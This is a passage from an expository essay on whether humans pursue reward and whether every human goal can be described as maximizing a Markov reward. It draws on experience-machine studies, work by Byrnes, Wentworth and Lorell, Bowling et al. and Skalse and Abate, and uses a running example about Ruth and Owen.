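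Something similar may happen in people. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied more than 3,000 people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom were taking drugs that mimic dopamine. About 17% of patients on the drugs had problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of those who weren't. Doctors hadn't assigned the drugs at random, so other differences between the two groups might explain part of the gap. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact to anything associated with the drug, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. A smoker might therefore crave a cigarette that she doesn't expect to enjoy.

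This undermines a familiar argument that people seek only pleasure. The argument is that people work hard for things, so they must expect to enjoy them. That doesn't follow if wanting can grow while liking doesn't. But Berridge distinguishes this "wanting", a pull triggered by cues, from the ordinary desire that goes into a plan. When Ruth plans a holiday, she may well be thinking about what she will enjoy.

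Philosophers also disagree about what pleasure does. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, compares two theories of the good or bad feeling in emotions and desires. In one, the feeling is an instruction about the experience itself, roughly "more of this!" In the other, which he prefers, it represents how good or bad something is for the creature that has the feeling. In the first theory, enjoying an evening with Owen would direct Ruth toward more such experiences. In the second, her enjoyment presents the evening as good, and she can pursue such evenings without pursuing the enjoyment.

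### Already in the machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to separate experience from everything else people want. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, thinking you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. Dan Weijers (2014) put the choice to students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 84% refused.

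People who refused to enter the experience machine may have been refusing to give up the life they knew. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along by mistake. They could stay or leave for their real life, which he described differently to different groups.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
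|---|---|
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If most people cared a great deal about living in reality, most of the last group should have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people's answers to Nozick depend heavily on a preference for the life they already have. Weijers tried to remove the effect of this preference by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. Students split almost evenly on which life would now be best for him.

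These studies weaken Nozick's argument that nearly everyone values reality over experience, but they give little support to the claim that people pursue reward. Someone who stays in De Brigard's machine keeps the people she thinks of as her friends, and she may be staying for their sake. To test whether she pursues reward itself, we would have to offer her only more reward, without familiar faces or a sense of achievement.

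We also can't be sure that people would do what they say. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes argues that people's stated values lean toward desires they are proud of. Saying "I care about my family" is itself an action, and a person choosing to say it is thinking mostly about how it makes her look, even if she is completely sincere. "I would choose the real world" also sounds admirable, so the 84% may be an overestimate.

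### Fifteen years to the first patient

Some goals look hard to explain by reward because the person has never achieved them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. No past reward for being a doctor can have strengthened her plan. The expected reward is also so distant that, at a discount factor of 0.99 per day, it counts for about a trillionth of a trillionth of its full size. To keep even half its value, it would need a daily factor of about 0.99987.

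Byrnes answers that the class is rewarding now. The student feels proud of taking the first step, and she tells her friends about it or imagines telling them. Similarly, someone saving for a car over three months enjoys being the kind of person who sticks to a plan, so she isn't just enduring something unpleasant for a later reward. As further evidence, Byrnes cites how people react to *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. Many assume that the donor really wants the job for its perks. He thinks they assume this because people so rarely carry out long plans that nobody around them admires. He also thinks earning to give became more common once there was a community that admired it.

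This explains well how she gets herself to study chemistry tonight, but it explains less about why she wants to be a doctor. Her friends might admire her just as much for becoming an engineer, and if admiration were her goal, she could save years of work by lying about her grades. Byrnes would say that lying wouldn't make her proud, because she would know she had lied. But then she is proud of getting closer to being a doctor, and her world model must represent that goal before approval can support it.

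Approval may not be necessary either. Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* describes how merely liking the thought of a future can lead someone to bring it about. Someone who likes the idea of a sandwich for dinner will also tend to like the more specific idea of walking to a particular deli for one, and may then get up and go. Similarly, the student could like the thought of treating patients, and the chemistry class could become attractive as part of that thought. Approval would then matter most on the evenings when the thought of patients wasn't enough to motivate the student. A few people must have earned to give before there was a community to admire them. Studying them would help test whether approval is necessary, although they may have been imagining admirers.

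### Money for Owen's children

Suppose Ruth leaves money in her will to Owen's children. She will get no reward when they receive it, because she will be dead. A reward theorist can answer that she gets her reward while writing the will, from imagining the children doing well and perhaps their gratitude.

That would explain why she calls the lawyer. We could find out what she is aiming at by offering her a choice. In one arrangement, the children get the money but the lawyer convinces her that they never will, so she spends her last years disappointed. In the other, they get nothing but she dies believing that she has provided for them. The second brings her more reward over the rest of her life. If she picks the first, the reward theorist can still say that it was more rewarding to think about at the moment of choice. He may be right, but the thought was rewarding because the children would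 get the money. She would still be aiming at the children's welfare, even if reward is part of how she chooses.

Ruth might pick the second arrangement, of course. Some people probably would, and for them the motivational claim would be closer to the truth.

### Wanting to stop wanting

A smoker who wants to quit has a craving she wishes she didn't have, even though satisfying it brings her reward. This might seem to conflict with the idea that people simply pursue reward. The simplest reply is that smoking takes away more reward later than it brings her now, so she wants to get rid of the craving because it keeps her from getting more reward overall.

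Byrnes accepts that people object to some cravings for this reason, but he thinks this is only part of the explanation. When the smoker imagines the taste of the smoke, she finds the thought attractive and may light up. When she pictures herself from the outside, as someone who can't keep her resolution, the same cigarette seems unattractive. What she does depends partly on which thought comes to mind and how strongly she feels about it. Approval Reward produces much of the feeling in the second case.

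The smoker wants to be a nonsmoker because people she admires think less of smoking. Approval therefore helps to explain the content of this goal as well as her motivation, which it didn't do for the medical student. Someone who lived among admirers of smoking might have the same craving and no wish to lose it. The difficult case is someone whose friends all smoke and who has never heard smoking criticized, but who decides, after watching her father die of lung cancer, that she doesn't want to want cigarettes. A reward theorist could reasonably explain her decision by fear or by love for her own children, but that explanation would no longer rely on approval.

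### Changing one's mind about honesty

Ruth used to think honesty only meant never saying anything false. When Owen's wife asked where he had been, Ruth gave an answer that was true but misleading. A colleague later asked how she would feel if someone did that to her. She realized she would feel deceived, concluded that misleading people with the truth is dishonest too, and stopped doing it.

A reward theorist can point out that this argument persuaded Ruth only because she already hated being deceived and wanted to be fair. In Byrnes's example of an argument that fails, someone tells you that it is important to wear pants with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise they would have an odd number. The reasoning is valid, but you don't care, because an odd number of belt loops doesn't seem bad to you. An argument that a policy would bring justice to the oppressed gets your attention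 because you already care about justice. Byrnes thinks such concerns can ultimately be traced to innate drives, mostly social ones.

Ruth reached her new view by noticing that two situations were alike in the way that mattered to her. Someone with the same rewards who didn't notice this would have kept the old view. So reward may explain why certain premises matter to her, but we also need her reasoning to explain the value she ended up with.

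Byrnes doesn't expect such reasoning to lead everyone to the same values, or even one person to a fixed set. Once Ruth likes a certain way of thinking, such as putting herself in the other person's position, it affects how she thinks afterward. She might have ended up with different values if she had heard the same arguments in another order. This makes it hard to say whether the colleague helped her discover her values or changed them.

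### Reward as evidence

Ruth would probably say that she had been wrong about honesty. People often talk about their values this way, saying that they thought they wanted a certain career but found it dull, or that as teenagers they were mistaken about what mattered in life. In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell took such remarks seriously and proposed that people have beliefs about their own values, and that the brain treats reward as evidence for those beliefs.

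In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys them, so she concludes that they are good. Then she learns that escamoles are ant larvae and feels disgusted, which counts as evidence against them. Next she hears that they are healthy. The news triggers no reward, but it raises her opinion again because she already believes health is valuable. Finally, she reflects that insects disgust her whatever she values, so she gives her disgust less weight.

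The last step is ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that eating escamoles conflicts with her values. She would feel disgust with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.1 if it didn't. Feeling disgusted then raises the 30% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. But if she knows that she would feel disgust at any insect with probability 0.8 even if eating it didn't conflict with her values, the 30% rises only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%.

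Wireheading loses its appeal for the same reason. If Ruth took the drug, she would get a flood of reward, but she would know that the drug had caused it and that it wasn't evidence of what was worth doing. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) compares such a reward to an optical illusion that we can discount once we know its source. He thinks the standard theory is wrong to treat reward as both the signal we learn from and the thing we try to get. We learn how far away a tree is from the light reaching our eyes, but our belief is about the tree, not the light. On his view, the brain similarly uses reward to learn about a quantity he calls basic value, which is what it actually tries to obtain.

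Nobody has found a list of Ruth's true values in her brain, which raises the question of what the evidence is about. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can still learn about him and predict what he will do, because the books describe him consistently. Similarly, Ruth has values to the extent that a consistent set of values would summarize and predict her rewards. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical claim. If people's rewards had no such pattern, their beliefs about values would have nothing to describe.

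Some objections concern who decides which rewards are misleading. A reader of their earlier essay gave the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill. She could say that the illness is distorting her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is well, and no further evidence would settle which is right. Wentworth replied that some uncertainty like this is normal. Even if we knew the speed of every particle in a gas, we would be slightly unsure of its temperature, and two people who started with different assumptions could reach slightly different estimates. That is true, but the disagreement about temperature would be tiny, whereas a disagreement about whether to enter an experience machine may depend entirely on how to interpret the uncertain rewards.

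Byrnes makes a related objection in his comments on the Harry Potter essay. Some people who take a drug say it is hacking their reward system, while others say they love it. He thinks the difference is often that the first group dislikes the idea of being drug users, perhaps for social reasons, and so describes the craving as something outside themselves. If so, people reject the rewards they would be ashamed to act on, rather than first working out which rewards are reliable, and approval explains much of what Wentworth and Lorell attribute to evidence.

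Another commenter imagined someone who has lost all her reward signals but has a device that lets her program new ones. She would probably use it to restore her old enjoyments, which suggests that her values can guide her rewards as well as the other way around. The reply was that she would be relying on stored beliefs about her values, much as an engineer might restore a lost database from a temporary copy, and that rewards are still normally the source of those beliefs. This is a fair answer if she restores exactly what she had, but it works less well if she makes herself enjoy exercise, because she would then be correcting her old rewards.

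de Font-Reaulx admits a further limit. His learner arrives at the right values only if reward isn't systematically misleading. If what mattered was eating healthily but the signal only responded to sugar, the learner would never find out through reward alone. Nobody can check whether human rewards mislead people in this way, because there is no independent measure of basic value to compare them with. He says that basic value need not exist outside the mind, just as we can explain the behavior of a man who pursues holiness without believing in holiness. That protects the theory from having to find basic value in the world, but it also makes it harder to say what would count as getting it wrong.

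Wentworth and Lorell offer a way to tell whether someone has discovered a value or changed one. They describe someone who thinks he values power, then finds that he is squeamish about stepping on others to get it. If he would have been just as squeamish at any earlier time, he was wrong about his values. Pregnancy and aging, by contrast, change values because they alter the rewards themselves. So if Ruth had felt but ignored a twinge of discomfort whenever she misled Owen's wife, her colleague helped her notice something she already valued. If she had felt nothing until that conversation, it is more natural to say that the argument gave her a new value.

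## Can every human goal be described as maximizing reward?

Even if Ruth never aims at reward, we might still describe her as maximizing it. Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, proposed in 2004 that we can describe every goal this way. According to his *reward hypothesis*, having a goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each moment. If he is right, then whatever Ruth wants for Owen, someone could in principle write down a reward function that ranks her options as she does.

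Sutton later made a bolder proposal about intelligence with three colleagues at DeepMind. Their paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), suggests that abilities such as perception, memory and language develop because they help an agent get more reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it put them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new openings in Go even though its only rewards were +1 for winning and −1 for losing, given at the end of each game.

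This proposal could be right and still explain little about values. Silver and his colleagues think that almost any reward would produce intelligence in a complex enough world. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might learn to build tools and persuade people to help, all without caring about anyone. So the proposal might explain how Ruth became good at understanding Owen, but not why she wants his life to go well. To explain that, we need to return to the reward hypothesis and ask whether a reward function can express what she wants.

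### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does over some period. The ranking also covers gambles between histories. They begin with four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

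| Axiom | What it requires of Ruth |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, she prefers one or finds them exactly as good |
| Transitivity | If she prefers Lisbon to Rome and Rome to Oslo, she prefers Lisbon to Oslo |
| Independence | If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water |
| Continuity | If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, some gamble between tea and water is exactly as good to her as coffee |

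If Ruth's ranking satisfies all four, we can give each history a number, its *utility*, so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward for an event as how much it raises the utility of the history so far. If her history has a utility of 3 and an evening with Owen brings it to 5, the evening's reward is 2.

But the same evening might be worth 2 after one history and −1 after another, so this reward can depend on Ruth's whole past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. To guarantee one, Bowling and his colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose an event *t* comes before one of two futures, *A* or *B*. Writing *u* for utility, the axiom requires that

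*u*(*t*, then *A*) − *u*(*t*, then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

Here γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary between events. If *A* is better than *B* by 10 and γ(*t*) is 0.9, then *A* must be better by 9 when *t* comes first. An earlier event can therefore shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies all five axioms.

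People's choices often violate the standard axioms, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goal is different from how they behave in pursuing it. That is a fair answer when people make mistakes, as when someone who wants to save money adds up a bill wrongly, but it doesn't help when the goal itself violates an axiom.

### Treating two children alike

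Suppose Owen's daughter has a birthday in March and his son has one in June. Ruth gives each of them either money or a book, and she doesn't mind which as long as both get the same. Both birthdays will come whatever she gives, so her actions don't affect which situation comes next.

We can try to describe her goal by assigning a reward to each gift on each birthday. Say money is worth 5 and a book is worth 3:

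| Daughter, in March | Son, in June | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Money (5) | Money (5) | 10 |
| Book (3) | Book (3) | 6 |
| Money (5) | Book (3) | 8 |
| Book (3) | Money (5) | 8 |

Giving money twice gets the highest total reward and giving books twice gets the lowest, although Ruth would be equally happy with either. Changing the numbers won't help, because the two consistent plans together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two inconsistent plans, so both pairs must have the same total (here 16). For each consistent plan to be better than each inconsistent one, the consistent pair would need a higher total. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both of the June rewards by the same factor.

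This example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where the agent should instead act differently in the two situations. The paper also describes an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Such goals are not rare. The researchers drew sets of acceptable behaviors at random in small artificial worlds, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, the sets included some that no Markov reward could express.

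To describe Ruth's goal, a reward function must rank the plans she would fall back on, as well as lead her to do something acceptable. The one in the table does lead her to do something acceptable, since it has her give money twice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that for any single fixed plan, some Markov reward makes it the best one. But suppose Ruth has no cash in March and gives the daughter a book. According to the table, she should now give the son money, since 8 is more than 6. If she cares about treating the children alike, she will give him a book instead.

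Ruth's goal violates temporal γ-indifference because what she gave in March changes which gift is better in June. If she gave money in March, then money is better than a book in June, but if she gave a book in March, the book is better.

### Adding the past to the situation

Rewards can capture Ruth's goal if the situation in June includes what she gave in March. "The son's birthday after his sister got money" and "the son's birthday after his sister got a book" are then different situations with their own rewards. If a matching gift earns 1 and any other gift earns 0, both consistent plans total 1 and both inconsistent plans total 0. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group resolved its own counterexample this way in 2022. *Rewarding Behaviors* used the same idea before the dispute, in an algorithm that turns many problems with history-dependent rewards into equivalent problems with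 ordinary ones.

Many human values need this repair because they depend on past events. Ruth's visit to Owen in the hospital on Tuesday means something different if she had promised to come that day. Gratitude, forgiveness and revenge also depend on who did what to whom. This isn't a serious problem for the reward hypothesis, because people remember such things.

But the number of possible complete records grows quickly. With two possible gifts on each of 30 birthdays, there are more than a billion. Ruth would never be in the same situation twice, so she couldn't learn from experience how much reward to expect in it. She only needs to know what she last gave the other child. But to pick out that detail, we already have to know that she cares about treating the children alike. Our description of the situation then explains much of her goal, and the reward adds little.

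Sometimes we also have to record how Ruth made a choice. Suppose she has one concert ticket and would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to either her son or her daughter. If giving it to the daughter is worth 4 and giving it to the son is worth 6, the toss has an expected reward of 5. Because this is an average of the two values, it can never be higher than both, so Ruth's preference violates independence. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single Markov reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Ruth's goal does not, because she wants to maximize the chance of whichever child is less likely to get the ticket. That chance is 0 if she hands over the ticket and 50% if she tosses a coin.

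We can fix this too by treating "the son got the ticket after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ruth picked the son". That seems reasonable, since the daughter would see a difference. But if we may redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, no choice could count against the reward hypothesis. To keep the hypothesis testable, we would have to decide which details matter to Ruth before we see what she chooses.

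The same fix helps with a disagreement about risk. Silver and his colleagues say that a single reward can represent an aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that replacing one Markov reward with another can't generally produce this aversion. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what someone already has. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million, but a billionaire might take the gamble. A reward can reflect this difference if it takes account of the person's wealth, but not otherwise.

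People also care about what they could do, even if they never do it. Ruth may want to live where she could reach Owen within a day if he needed her. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal*. In any particular world, some ordinary reward function will express a modal goal. If Owen lives in Lisbon, we could list the cities within a day's travel and give Ruth a reward for living in one of them. But if an airline cancels its flights, the list will be wrong, so no single list works in every world. We could avoid this by making "within a day of Owen" part of the situation. Ruth could then use her world model to work out whether it is true.

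Whether all this refutes the reward hypothesis depends on what we count as part of a situation. Skalse and Abate conclude that the hypothesis fails in another paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They are thinking of engineers, who have to write a reward function before they know the details of the world in which a program will use it. A reward that needs a new list of cities for every timetable is not much use to an engineer. Someone describing a human being can count more as part of the situation, because a person's own picture of it already includes promises, past gifts and flight times.

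### Values with no common measure

In other cases, more detail about the situation may not help. Ruth may still find no way to rank keeping Owen's secret against being honest with his wife. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable* or *incomparable*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the completeness axiom rules out such values. It quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, it may make no sense to ask whether happiness is greater than justice, or a walk on the beach greater than breakfast, without saying in what respect.

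Being torn in this way is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana has compared them and found them equal, so a small improvement to either should settle the choice. Suppose Ruth is torn between keeping the secret and telling the truth, and then learns that keeping it would also spare her an awkward train journey with Owen's wife. If she is just as torn as before, the two options weren't equal.

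A defender of completeness can reply that Ruth has a preference but hasn't yet worked out what it is. Sometimes that will be true, and she will later say that she had known all along. The defender could also say that she has to do something and that her choice reveals her preference. This is less convincing, because she might toss a coin out of desperation, and she could regret either choice for the rest of her life.

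Using several rewards fits Ruth's position better. Suppose keeping the secret scores 8 for loyalty and 2 for honesty, while telling the truth scores 2 for loyalty and 8 for honesty. If we count one option as better only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, neither option is better. That remains true if a small advantage raises the loyalty score for keeping the secret to 9, which is what we would expect if she remains torn.

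Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver's group in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing for several rewards. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express more than one can, but point out that any goal that needs several violates at least one axiom. Having several rewards also doesn't settle what Ruth should do about the secret. She could give loyalty twice the weight of honesty, so that keeping the secret is worth 18 and telling the truth 12, but then each choice would again have a single value and she would no longer be torn. Several rewards can describe her conflict, but using them means giving up Sutton's claim that one is enough.

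People sometimes also say that one value comes absolutely before another. Ruth might say that no amount of money could make up for Owen's death. If she meant this strictly, she would violate continuity, because she would prefer a small sum of money for certain to any gamble on a larger sum that put his life at risk, however small the risk. But she drives him to the airport to save him the taxi fare, despite the tiny chance of a fatal crash. This suggests that she values his life enormously rather than absolutely, and a single reward can express that.

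### Why someone wants a vaccine

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) has a different objection to using a single number. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, he argues that it hides how a person's values depend on one another. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can show how much she wants each, but not that she wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu.

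Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her. If she finds out that she is already immune, its value drops to 0, while avoiding the flu is still worth 10. Someone who knew only the values 1.5 and 10 couldn't have predicted that drop, because they wouldn't know that she values the vaccine as a way to avoid the flu. Knowing how people's values depend on one another also lets us guess what they value without seeing them choose. De Font-Reaulx is confident that the French president's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten his health.

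A reward function can preserve this structure if we combine it with a world model. Miriam gets a reward of 10 for avoiding the flu and none for the vaccine itself, so the vaccine's value of 1.5 comes from her beliefs about it. De Font-Reaulx agrees that model-based reinforcement learning can do this, but he criticizes researchers who put all of a person's values into one list of numbers.

This works best when one thing is a means to another, as a vaccine is a means to health. Ruth's honesty with Owen doesn't seem to be a means to friendship in that way. She may think of it as part of being his friend. A world model that represents only causes and effects would leave this out, so we would need one that also represents what friendship consists of.

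### Describing a goal and explaining it

A researcher who watches Miriam get vaccinated every autumn could describe her as maximizing a reward for vaccination. He would predict her choices correctly until she became immune, but he would be wrong about why she made them. De Font-Reaulx points out that fitting a function to someone's choices recovers her preferences, not the reward that helped produce them.

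Silver and his colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, any behavior can be encoded as maximizing a reward chosen for that purpose. So finding a reward function that fits Ruth's behavior is no evidence that reward shaped her goal. A function that gives a reward of 1 when the gifts match would fit whether her mother had praised her for sharing or she had copied a fair-minded aunt. We could also write her goal as a set of preferred probabilities, as in active inference, or as a small program that checks whether the gifts match. To find out whether reward shaped her goal, we would have to look at how she acquired it.

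Ruth may have learned a goal through reward even if no reward function describes it. Abel and his colleagues deliberately left aside how reward affects learning, so their proofs don't rule this out. Skalse and Abate found that a single Markov reward usually can't express three kinds of goal, but they also describe reinforcement learning methods for all three. One method keeps several rewards separate and gradually adjusts behavior to improve some combination of them, which doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

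Ruth may have learned both loyalty and honesty through reward. But if she rarely had to choose between them, she would not have learned from reward how much loyalty to give up for honesty, and she could reach middle age without any answer to what she should tell Owen's wife.
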